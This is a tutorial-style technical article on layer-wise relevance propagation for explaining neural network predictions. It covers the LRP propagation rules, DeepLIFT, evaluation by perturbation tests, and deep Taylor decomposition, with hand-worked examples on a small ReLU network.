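# Relevance propagation for explaining neural networks: the layer rules, the domains they suit, and how they fail

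## What a relevance score is and how it is tested

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a high score for the class "car". LRP passes that score backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. Engineers use relevance scores to check what a network relies on. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe a competition-winning model that was found to recognise horses by a copyright tag in the pictures.

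LRP is one of many attribution methods. An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. A feature may be a pixel, a word or the measured activity of a gene. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) warns against treating these scores as causal effects. Interpreting them causally requires assumptions about how the data arose, which papers rarely state.

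### The network and its gradient

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers through which numbers flow one way, from input to output. Each layer consists of simple units, the neurons. A neuron multiplies every incoming value by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Very often that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Write $a_i$ for the output of neuron $i$ in one layer, $w_{ij}$ for the weight on its connection to neuron $j$ in the next, and $b_j$ for the bias of neuron $j$. Then

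$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = \max(0, z_j).$$

The quantity $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and most of what follows depends on it.

A classifier's last layer has one neuron per class. Each neuron's raw output, called the logit, can be read as the amount of evidence the network has found for that class. A softmax function usually converts the logits into probabilities, but each probability depends on the logits of all the classes, so explanation methods generally start from the logit. We write it as $f(x)$, where $x$ is the input.

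Training adjusts a network's weights using backpropagation, which applies the chain rule to compute derivatives from the last layer to the first. A ReLU passes the derivative through unchanged if the neuron is active and blocks it otherwise. Backpropagation can also run on a trained network, from the logit down to the input, to compute the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. Gradient saliency uses this derivative, or its size, as the attribution.

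### Sensitivity and relevance

Gradient saliency measures how the score would change if a feature changed slightly, not how much of the current score the feature accounts for. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector. The gradient shows "what makes this image more/less a car", while dividing the score among the pixels shows what makes it a car at all. The squared derivatives sum to the squared length of the gradient, which has no fixed relation to $f(x)$.

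The score's sensitivity to a feature can differ from that feature's contribution, even in a model with two features. Let $f(x) = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and let the input be $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 8$, so that the score is 4. The derivatives are 3 and 0.5 for every input, so by gradient saliency the first feature matters six times as much as the second. Yet the first feature is absent, and the whole score comes from the second. Both answers are correct, because the gradient shows which feature to change to raise the score, while the contributions explain why the score is 4.

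The simplest attribution of the second sort is gradient times input, the derivative for each feature multiplied by that feature's value:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the example, it gives 0 and 4. A feature gets a high score only if it is present and the output is sensitive to it. For ReLU networks without biases, the scores also add up exactly to $f(x)$. This is because the set of active neurons stays fixed around almost any input, so the network behaves there like a linear model with no constant term, whose output is the sum of its weighted inputs. Biases break this equality because they don't belong to any input feature. A feature with the value zero always scores zero, even when zero stands for a black pixel and the blackness is evidence. In deep networks, the gradient can also change sharply between nearly identical inputs, which is one reason to divide the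 output score layer by layer instead.

### Passing the score backwards

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, July 2015) introduced the method. Montavon, Samek and Müller note that Landecker and colleagues had already propagated scores backwards in hierarchical networks. Bach and colleagues gave the idea a general form and applied it to the deep image classifiers of the time. Researchers have since applied the method to recurrent networks and k-means clustering, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* page.

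The procedure needs one ordinary forward pass, to record the activations, and one backward pass. The backward pass begins by setting the relevance of the output neuron to $f(x)$. From there each neuron $j$ hands its relevance $R_j$ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, and each lower neuron adds up what it receives:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

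Suppose a neuron without a bias has a relevance of 2 and two inputs that contribute 6 and −2. The contributions sum to 4, so the first input gets $\tfrac{6}{4} \times 2 = 3$ and the second gets $\tfrac{-2}{4} \times 2 = -1$. The second share is negative because that input lowered the sum. The two shares add up to the neuron's relevance of 2.

This last property is conservation. If it holds at every neuron, it holds for every layer, and the total at the input equals the score:

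$$\sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \dots = f(x).$$

Montavon, Samek and Müller compare the conservation of relevance to an electrical circuit, where the current entering a junction must equal the current leaving it. In practice relevance is only approximately conserved, because a bias absorbs the fraction $b_j / z_j$ of its neuron's relevance and has no input to pass it to. A worse problem arises when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 6 and −5.99 sum to 0.01, so the formula assigns them 600 and −599 times the neuron's relevance. Bach and colleagues proposed two variants of the formula to prevent this, and later work has added more.

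Relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged. The formula divides it using only the contributions to the neuron's sum, so it works even for neurons whose activation function has no derivative. LRP is also fast. In timings by Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, it produced 204 explanations per second for a standard image network, compared with 2.4 for covering up one patch after another and recording the drop in the score.

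Conservation is far too weak a requirement to prove that an explanation is right. Bach and colleagues noted that a decomposition that conserves relevance is neither unique nor sure to mean anything. Their counterexample takes a linear classifier and divides $f(x)$ in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The shares add up to $f(x)$, but they all have the same sign as the prediction, so no feature can count as evidence against it. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) give two cruder cases in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. One spreads the score evenly over all $d$ pixels, so that each gets $f(x)/d$, and the other assigns the whole score to the first pixel. Both conserve relevance for every image, but they use nothing the network computed except the score itself.

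Someone has to choose the propagation rule, the formula that divides a neuron's relevance. The choice depends on the domain, which here means both the range of values that can enter a layer (any real number, say, or only non-negative ones) and the kind of data, such as photographs, text or measurements from cells. Sarpong and Commey count the conservation rule as an assumption, and they hold that every attribution method of this kind has to make some. These assumptions matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

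### Heatmaps

An image's relevance scores usually appear as a heatmap, a picture of the same size in which colour represents the score, often red for positive and blue for negative. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, and the pixel's score is the sum of their relevance.

Bach and colleagues divided each heatmap by its largest absolute value, so the strongest pixel always gets full colour. If the class is not in the picture, stray scores can then look meaningful. When that is a risk, they suggest scaling over a set of images instead.

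A heatmap can give positive relevance to pixels outside the object and negative relevance to parts of the object itself. In Bach and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the blank space at the top of a "4" received strong positive relevance for the class "4". The same space received negative relevance for the class "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there. An aeroplane classifier seemed to use the blue sky around the plane, and the tail consistently received negative scores. A heatmap that marked only the whole plane might look better but describe the classifier less accurately.

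### The perturbation test

A heatmap can look convincing and still be wrong. Samek, Montavon and colleagues point out that there is generally no correct answer to compare it with, because an expert would already have to understand how the network decides in order to write one down. The usual substitute is the perturbation test, also known as pixel flipping, which removes the features in order, most relevant first, and records how fast the network's output score falls. If the heatmap has found what the network uses, the score should fall steeply.

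Bach and colleagues ran the first version of this test on handwritten digits, with pixels coded from −1 for white to 1 for black, so that flipping a pixel meant changing its sign. On roughly a thousand 3s and a thousand 4s, the score for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance, but only very slowly when they flipped those with relevance near zero. Flipping the top pixels of a 3 tended to turn it into an 8.

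Photographs have no such natural flip. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values instead. They altered the 100 most relevant squares of each image one after another, 15.7% of the picture in all, and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve:

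$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is their total number and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. A larger value means an earlier and deeper fall.

On 5,040 images from each of three data sets, LRP scored highest. Deconvolution, an older method that projects activations back to the pixels and discards negative evidence, came second. Gradient saliency came last, and on one data set it did worse than removing squares in random order. That data set differed from the one used to train the classifier, which may have made the classifier's gradients less reliable. The group that invented LRP ran the comparison. They argue that the test does not favour their method, since the test makes no use of conservation. This argument seems right but limited.

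A deeper flaw in the test is that a photograph with squares of coloured static in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture looks strange, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant in images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The accuracy of a network that scored 76.68% on clean images dropped to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so much of the information was still there, and most of the drop had come from the unfamiliarity of the images. Samek and colleagues' 2015 test alters under a sixth of each picture, and every method faces the same distortion, so its ranking of methods is more reliable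 than the size of any one drop, though the ranking could still be affected.

A fast fall can also mislead. In the 2020 review, integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the actual one, gave by far the steepest initial drop. Yet after 10% of the pixels were removed, a picture of a dog had lost most of its score and still looked almost intact. The method had found the pixels that most easily fool the network, which are not necessarily the ones that show the dog.

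Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the remedy. They remove the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train new networks from scratch and measure how much accuracy falls. By this test, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. The study did not include LRP. Retraining changes the question, however, because the network being tested is no longer the one that produced the heatmap. The problem appears in their own toy example, where four of sixteen features carry information about the label and a deliberately wrong ranking removes the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly, which they count as a misleading sign that the ranking is good. But all sixteen features share a common noise, and a linear model can use the twelve to cancel it, so the original model may well have depended on them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*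 (2023) adds that the accuracy a retrained network can reach depends on how much the altered images still reveal about the class, which is a property of the images more than of the network being explained.

Researchers still use the perturbation test but are warier of it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists choices that can affect the result, including the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether one tracks the score of the predicted class or the true one. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which presents an attribution method for a recent type of image model, runs its evaluation on 1,000 images twice, filling removed pixels first with the mean colour and then with a blurred version of the picture, because the ranking of methods can change with the replacement. A randomisation check, which swaps trained weights for random ones and compares the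 heatmaps, avoids the problem of unfamiliar images because it leaves the input unchanged.

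## The basic rules worked by hand on a small network

The formula that Bach and colleagues started from is one of several ways to divide a neuron's relevance. The differences between them are easiest to see in a network small enough to calculate by hand, with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 3x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

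For the input $x = (1, 2)$, the hidden neurons have the values $h_1 = 4$ and $h_2 = 1$, so the score is $f = 2$. The input $x_2$ supports the score by raising $h_1$, which increases the score, and by lowering $h_2$, which reduces it. The input $x_1$ raises both hidden neurons, so it has opposing effects on the score. The rules differ mainly in how they treat such effects.

### LRP-0 and the epsilon rule

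The plain formula, in which each lower neuron receives the share $z_{ij}/z_j$ of the upper neuron's relevance, is called LRP-0. The contributions to the output are 4 and −2, which sum to 2, the relevance to be divided. $h_1$ therefore receives 4 and $h_2$ receives −2. Each input contributed 2 to $h_1$, so $h_1$ passes 2 to each. The contributions to $h_2$ are 3 and −2, which sum to 1, so $x_1$ receives $\tfrac{3}{1} \times (-2) = -6$ and $x_2$ receives $\tfrac{-2}{1} \times (-2) = 4$. In total, $x_1$ has −4 and $x_2$ has 6. These sum to 2, as conservation requires, but both scores are larger in magnitude than the output.

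The epsilon rule, LRP-ε, adds a small constant to the denominator so that it can't come close to zero:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

With $\epsilon = 1$, a large value chosen to make the effect visible, the output divides by 3 instead of 2 and passes 2.67 to $h_1$ and −1.33 to $h_2$. Then $h_1$ divides by 5 and $h_2$ by 2, which gives the inputs −0.93 and 2.40. These sum to 1.47, so $\epsilon$ has absorbed 0.53 of the original 2. A neuron with the sum $z_j$ loses the fraction $\epsilon/(z_j + \epsilon)$ of its relevance, so $h_1$ loses a fifth and $h_2$ loses half. In their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, Samek and colleagues count this loss as a benefit because it suppresses neurons whose contributions are weak or contradictory.

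The constant can be far smaller. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) used $10^{-16}$, which only prevents division by zero, while *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used 0.1 to get a smoother result. Names also vary. The rule the 2019 paper calls "ε-stabilized" keeps only positive contributions, which makes it a version of the z-plus rule below.

### Favouring positive contributions

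The gamma rule, LRP-γ, leaves negative weights alone and enlarges positive ones. Writing $w^+$ for $\max(0, w)$,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ every positive weight doubles. The contributions to the output become 8 and −2, so $h_1$ receives $\tfrac{8}{6} \times 2 = 2.67$ and $h_2$ receives −0.67. Neuron $h_1$ passes 1.33 to each input. The contributions to $h_2$ become 6 and −2, so it passes −1 to $x_1$ and 0.33 to $x_2$. In total, $x_1$ receives 0.33 and $x_2$ receives 1.67, which still sum to the output of 2. The relevance of $x_1$ was −4 under LRP-0 and is now slightly positive.

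As $\gamma$ grows, the negative contributions matter less. At $\gamma = 10$ the scores are 0.95 and 1.05. In the limit, as *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes, the gamma rule becomes the z-plus rule, which drops negative contributions. Under z-plus, $h_1$ receives the whole 2 and splits it evenly, so each input gets 1. This rule suits layers whose inputs cannot be negative. It has no parameter to tune, and Samek and colleagues suggest it as a first try for the hidden layers of an unfamiliar ReLU network. But the scores of 1 and 1 don't show that $x_1$ raises $h_2$, which lowers the output.

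Z-plus is also a special case of the alpha-beta rule, which divides positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives z-plus. Another common choice is $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends for sharp heatmaps that still show contradicting evidence. The sign convention for $\beta$ differs between papers. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), for example, requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so the same setting appears there as $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$.

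*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) lists the alpha-beta rule among those that guarantee conservation. The small network shows that a neuron conserves relevance under this rule only if it has contributions of both signs. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the output passes 4 to $h_1$ and −2 to $h_2$, which sum to the score of 2. But $h_1$ has no negative contributions, so the second fraction in the formula is 0/0. If it counts as zero, nothing offsets the doubled positive part, and $h_1$ passes on 8 after receiving 4. The inputs get 0 and 6, three times the score in total. The 2019 paper on graph networks reports a related problem in practice. The rule with $\beta \neq 0$ was unstable when inputs or weights contained many zeros, so the paper used only positive contributions.

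### What biases absorb

The relevance assigned to a bias is not passed to the inputs, so the inputs' total can be less or more than the score. If $h_1$ had a bias of 1, its value would be 5 and the score would be 3. Under LRP-0, the inputs would still receive −4 and 6, a total of 2, and the bias would receive 1. With a bias of −1, the score would be 1 and the inputs would again receive a total of 2, which exceeds the score. The alpha-beta rule groups positive biases with the positive contributions and negative biases with the negative contributions, so z-plus ignores negative biases.

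Leaving the bias out of the denominator would divide all the relevance among the inputs. With the bias of 1, $h_1$ would then pass 2.5 to each input, and the final scores of −3.5 and 6.5 would add up to 3. Conservation would hold again, but the inputs would get credit for a constant that doesn't depend on their values.

### LRP-0 equals gradient times input

The scores −4 and 6 also come from a much simpler calculation. Both hidden neurons are active, so the derivatives of $f$ are $2 - 2 \times 3 = -4$ for $x_1$ and $1 - 2 \times (-1) = 3$ for $x_2$. Multiplying them by the inputs 1 and 2 gives −4 and 6.

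This is no accident. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 always equals gradient times input, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, showed. The proof goes backwards through the layers. It claims that the relevance of every neuron is its activation times the derivative of the score with respect to that activation:

$$R_j = a_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

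At the output this holds because the relevance is $f$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it holds for one layer, and consider neuron $i$ in the layer below. An active neuron $j$ has $a_j = z_j$, so the denominator of LRP-0 cancels:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j c_j = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, c_j = a_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}.$$

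The last step uses the chain rule. An inactive neuron has zero relevance, so it passes none on, just as its ReLU blocks the derivative. The claim therefore holds for the lower layer too, and repeating the argument layer by layer extends it to the inputs.

The cancellation requires $z_j$ to include the bias. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for networks without biases, while Shrikumar and colleagues include biases in the denominator, so they don't need that restriction. The statements are compatible. With biases, the scores still equal gradient times input, but they no longer add up to $f$.

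Sarpong and Commey also state the result for LRP-ε, but there it is exact only as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. With $\epsilon = 1$, the scores on the small network were −0.93 and 2.40, which are not proportional to −4 and 6. The 2016 paper also treated the alpha-beta rule as another numerical fix that gradient times input makes unnecessary. That is a mistake, because z-plus gives 1 and 1 on the same network. The equivalence holds for LRP-0 and, approximately, for LRP-ε with a small constant.

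### Any of these rules as a modified gradient

The same notation gives a convenient way to compute the other rules. Write $w'_{ij}$ for the weights after a rule has changed them and $z'_j$ for the sum they produce. The factors $c$ then follow

$$c_i = \sum_j w'_{ij}\, \frac{a_j}{z'_j}\, c_j, \qquad R_i = a_i c_i.$$

LRP-0 uses the original weights, and the ratio $a_j/z'_j$ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so the formula is ordinary backpropagation. The gamma rule uses $w + \gamma w^+$, z-plus uses $w^+$, and LRP-ε keeps the original weights but adds $\epsilon$ to the denominator. The alpha-beta rule needs two such terms, one for each sign.

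A programmer can therefore leave the backward pass to standard software and change only the forward pass. Each layer computes $z'_j$ and multiplies it by the ratio $a_j/z'_j$, which the backward pass treats as a constant. The layer's output is still $a_j$, so the prediction does not change, but the derivatives do. Multiplying the modified gradient by the input then gives the relevance. With $\gamma = 1$, the ratios are $\tfrac{2}{6}$ at the output, $\tfrac{4}{8}$ at $h_1$ and $\tfrac{1}{4}$ at $h_2$. The modified gradient is 0.33 and 0.83, whereas the true gradient is −4 and 3. Multiplying the modified gradient by the inputs 1 and 2 gives the relevances 0.33 and 1.67 found above.

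Samek and colleagues used this approach for two standard image networks in their review of explanation methods. They describe the gamma rule as a smoothed version of the chain rule, comparable to averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the input but needing only one backward pass. They also note that the rule biases the gradient towards positive values.

### Where the noise comes from

When $x_1$ stays at 1 and $x_2$ rises from 2.99 to 3.01, the sum inside $h_2$ falls from 0.01 to −0.01, so the neuron switches off. The score rises only from 4.97 to 5.01, but under LRP-0 the relevance of $x_1$ jumps from −4 to 2, and that of $x_2$ falls from 8.97 to 3.01.

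Just before the switch, $h_2$ has a relevance of only −0.02, and its two contributions, 3 and −2.99, nearly cancel, leaving a sum of 0.01. LRP-0 therefore gives $x_1$ a relevance of −6, which is $3/0.01 = 300$ times the neuron's relevance. This −6 vanishes at once when the neuron switches off. The gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ turns the contributions into 6 and −2.99, whose sum is 3.01, so $x_1$ receives only about twice the neuron's relevance. The total relevance of $x_1$ then moves from 1.98 to 2.00 when the neuron switches off.

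| Rule | Relevance of $x_1$, $x_2$ at (1, 2) | Total | Relevance of $x_1$ as $x_2$ goes from 2.99 to 3.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −4, 6 | 2 | −4 → 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | −0.93, 2.40 | 1.47 | 1.34 → 1.39 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0.33, 1.67 | 2 | 1.98 → 2.00 |
| z-plus (α = 1, β = 0) | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.99 → 2.00 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 0, 6 | 6 | −1.97 → 8.00 |

The last row is surprising because this rule was meant to cure instability. Before the switch, $h_2$ is the only neuron that contributes negatively to the output, so it receives the entire negative share, −4.97, even though it contributed only −0.02. In a wide layer, many neurons split the negative share, so the effect should be much milder.

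A deep network has many such switches, so its gradient can be noisy almost everywhere. The stable rules avoid this noise by departing from the gradient, and the user chooses how far. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* calls this the main weakness of the modified rules, because their parameters need tuning to the data set.

### DeepLIFT: measuring from a reference

A different answer to the same problem is DeepLIFT, which explains the difference between the network's output and its output for a chosen reference input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, require the contributions of the inputs to add up to that difference:

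$$\sum_i C_i = f(x) - f(x^0),$$

where $x^0$ is the reference. The method runs the network on both inputs and records how far every neuron differs between the two runs. In a weighted sum, input $i$ contributes its weight times its own difference, and biases drop out because they are the same in both runs. A ReLU then scales all these contributions by one factor, the change in its output divided by the change in its sum. This is the Rescale rule. The factors multiply backwards through the network as derivatives do, so one backward pass is enough.

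With the reference (0, 0), every neuron has a reference value of 0. Both ReLU factors are 1, and the contributions are −4 and 6, as under LRP-0. Gradient times input has this zero reference built in. With the reference (1, 0), the reference values are 2 and 3 for the hidden neurons and −4 for the output. The input $x_1$ equals its reference value, so it gets 0. The input $x_2$ differs from its reference value by 2 and has a factor of 3, so it gets 6, which equals the change in the output, $2 - (-4)$. The contribution of $x_1$ therefore depends on the reference. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-zero reference, which matches the background of the images. For DNA, they used the expected frequency of each letter or averaged the scores over shuffled versions of the sequence.

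Differences from a reference can carry information where the gradient is zero. Take $y = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at $x = (1, 1)$. The output is at its maximum of 1, so small changes to either input have no effect, and gradient times input gives both inputs zero. DeepLIFT compares $x$ with the reference $(0, 0)$, where $y = 0$, and gives each input 0.5.

The 2017 paper also presents DeepLIFT as a way to avoid sudden jumps, using the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10. As the input passes 10, gradient times input jumps from 0 to just over 10, while the DeepLIFT contribution grows smoothly from 0. On the small network, whether DeepLIFT avoids jumps depends on the reference. With (1, 0), moving $x_2$ from 2.99 to 3.01 changes its contribution only from 8.97 to 9.01. With (0, 0), the relevance of $x_1$ still jumps from −4 to 2, because the reference places $h_2$ exactly at its switching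 point.

The Rescale rule can also hide an input that matters. The smaller of two numbers can be computed as $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. For the input (5, 3) and a zero reference, the Rescale rule gives 0 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$, although the result depends on both. A second rule, RevealCancel, measures the effect of a neuron's positive contributions with and without the negative ones and averages the two results, then does the same for the negative contributions. It gives 1.5 to each input. On the small network it gives −2 and 4. These are the Shapley values for a zero reference, meaning that each is the change in the score when that input is switched on, averaged over both orders of switching on the inputs.

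The experiments in the 2017 paper favor DeepLIFT over gradient times input. The digit test erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to turn one digit into another, and RevealCancel chose the pixels best. On simulated DNA with planted binding patterns, gradient times input rose abruptly once a pattern was moderately strong and then barely distinguished stronger ones. Using RevealCancel in every layer added noise on the DNA task, and using the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers reduced it. The experiments give little evidence about LRP as people now use it, because the paper used gradient times input in place of LRP, partly because no fast implementation was available, and gradient times input can stand in only for LRP-0.

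### Formal properties

Sarpong and Commey compare attribution methods by the mathematical properties they satisfy. They credit LRP with three:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores.
- **Continuity:** the scores change without jumps as the input changes.

Conservation, linearity and continuity each fail for some rules. LRP-ε loses relevance, and so does any rule that lets biases absorb it. LRP-0 is linear, but z-plus is not. Z-plus gives the two inputs relevances of 1 and 1 when explaining $h_1 - 2h_2$, and 1 and 0 when explaining $h_2$. A linear rule would give 2 and 1 for their sum, $h_1 - h_2$, but z-plus gives 1.5 and 1.5. LRP-0 is discontinuous where $h_2$ switches on or off. Sarpong and Commey's table lists gradient times input as only conditionally continuous, and for ReLU networks that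 method gives the same result as LRP-0.

Three further properties hold only under certain conditions. First, if changing one feature alone changes the output, that feature should get a non-zero score. LRP-0 violates this in the saturated example, where the bias receives all the relevance. Second, a feature the function ignores should get zero. Third, two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation. Z-plus can violate the second and third. If we add a third input, $x_3 = 2$, and two hidden neurons that copy it, one added to the output and one subtracted, the function is unchanged, but z-plus now gives each of the three inputs 0.67. Under LRP-0, the two copies cancel and $x_3$ gets 0.

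The table lists LRP as lacking consistency, the related property of monotonicity, and symmetry. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes to rely on that feature as much as before or more. As an example of asymmetry, the minimum of two numbers doesn't depend on their order, but with the formula above and the input (3, 3), LRP-0 gives 3 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

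## A two-digit detector: choosing the rule from the input domain

The formal properties rule out some formulas for dividing relevance, but they don't determine which of the remaining ones to use in a given layer. In 2015 Montavon and colleagues proposed deriving the rule from the values that a layer's input can take. Their theory, deep Taylor decomposition, handles one neuron at a time. It compares the neuron's actual input with a root point, an input at which the neuron's relevance is zero. It then divides the relevance among the input values that differ between the two, according to how much each difference affects the neuron.

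They first tried the theory on a network that looks at two handwritten digits side by side, in an image of 28 by 56 pixels, and reports whether a 0, 1, 2 or 3 is present. The other digit, a distractor, is between 4 and 9. Pixel values run from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. The 1,568 pixels feed 400 hidden ReLU neurons, and the output is the sum of their activations:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big), \qquad f(x) = \sum_j a_j.$$

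The training target was 100 for an image with a digit to detect and 0 for an image without one, so every positive image has about the same amount of relevance to distribute. Montavon and colleagues also kept every bias at or below zero during training. Each neuron therefore outputs zero when all its inputs are zero, which guarantees that it has a root point.

Here a heatmap must conserve relevance and give no pixel a negative score. The second requirement assumes that nothing in the image is evidence against the digit. If the detector outputs zero for an image, the two requirements together force every pixel's score to be zero, so positive and negative scores cannot cancel.

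### One expansion per neuron

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a chosen point plus its slope there times the distance from that point. If the function is zero at the chosen point, the approximation consists only of the slope terms, one per input. One way to explain the whole network at once is therefore to find a similar image that scores zero and use the slopes there. For a photograph of a building, that could be the same photograph with the building blurred out. But searching for the nearest such image is slow and can fail. Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this search with an easy problem at every neuron.

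In the step from the output to the hidden layer, the root point is where all hidden activations are zero, because activations can't be negative and so their sum is zero only there. The slope is 1 for every neuron, so each hidden neuron receives its own activation as relevance, $R_j = a_j$.

The next step divides $R_j$ among the pixels. If $R_j$ is zero, there is nothing to divide. Otherwise, start at the actual input $x$ and move in some direction $v$ until the neuron is just about to switch off:

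$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i - t\,v_i, \qquad R_j - t \sum_i v_i w_{ij} = 0.$$

The second equation gives the distance $t$. The neuron is active all the way from $x$ to the root $\tilde{x}$, so $R_j$ is linear there and the expansion has no error. Input $i$ receives the slope $w_{ij}$ times the distance $x_i - \tilde{x}_i = t\,v_i$, so

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

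The direction $v$ therefore determines the rule. The shares always add up to $R_j$, even if the neuron has a negative bias, because the bias has already lowered $R_j$ and does not appear in the denominator.

### Three domains and their rules

The input domain matters because the root point should be an input that the layer could actually receive. For example, the neuron $h_1 = \max(0, 2x_1 + x_2)$ in the small network has an activation of 4 at the input $(1, 2)$, and z-plus gave it a relevance of 2, half its activation. If we assume that this ratio stays fixed, the function to expand is $0.5\max(0, 2x_1 + x_2)$, with slopes of 1 in $x_1$ and 0.5 in $x_2$.

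If the inputs can be any real numbers, the natural choice is the nearest root. The shortest way to it runs along the weights, so $v_i = w_{ij}$, and the result is the w-squared rule:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \cdot \frac{w_{ij}^2}{w_{1j}^2 + w_{2j}^2 + \cdots}.$$

From $(1, 2)$ this leads to the root $(-0.6, 1.2)$. The inputs move by 1.6 and 0.8, and multiplying these distances by the slopes gives relevances of 1.6 and 0.4. The formula doesn't use the input values, so at $(2, 0)$, where the activation is the same, the second input would still get 0.4 even though it contributes nothing.

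If the inputs can't be negative, as in any layer that follows a ReLU, the root $(-0.6, 1.2)$ is impossible. Montavon and colleagues then shrink the inputs with positive weights towards zero and leave the others unchanged, so $v_i = x_i$ where the weight is positive and 0 elsewhere. The neuron can't activate once the positively weighted inputs reach zero, so there must be a root at or before that point. This direction gives the z-plus rule. For $h_1$ the root is $(0, 0)$ and the relevances are 1 and 1.

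Pixels lie between a lowest value $l_i \le 0$ and a highest value $h_i \ge 0$. Here the search lowers the positively weighted inputs towards $l_i$ and raises the negatively weighted ones towards $h_i$. The result is the z-B rule, where B stands for the box of allowed values. Writing $w^-$ for $\min(0, w)$, the rule divides $R_j$ among the inputs in proportion to the terms

$$(x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}^-.$$

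For a range of −1 to 3, the two terms for $h_1$ are $(1 + 1) \times 2 = 4$ and $(2 + 1) \times 1 = 3$, so the relevances are $\tfrac{4}{7} \times 2 = 1.14$ and $\tfrac{3}{7} \times 2 = 0.86$.

| Input domain | Search direction | Rule | Root for $h_1$ at (1, 2) | Relevance of $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any real number | Along the weights | w-squared | (−0.6, 1.2) | 1.6, 0.4 |
| Zero or more | Positively weighted inputs to zero | z-plus | (0, 0) | 1, 1 |
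| −1 to 3 | Each input to its least favourable bound | z-B | (−0.14, 0.29) | 1.14, 0.86 |

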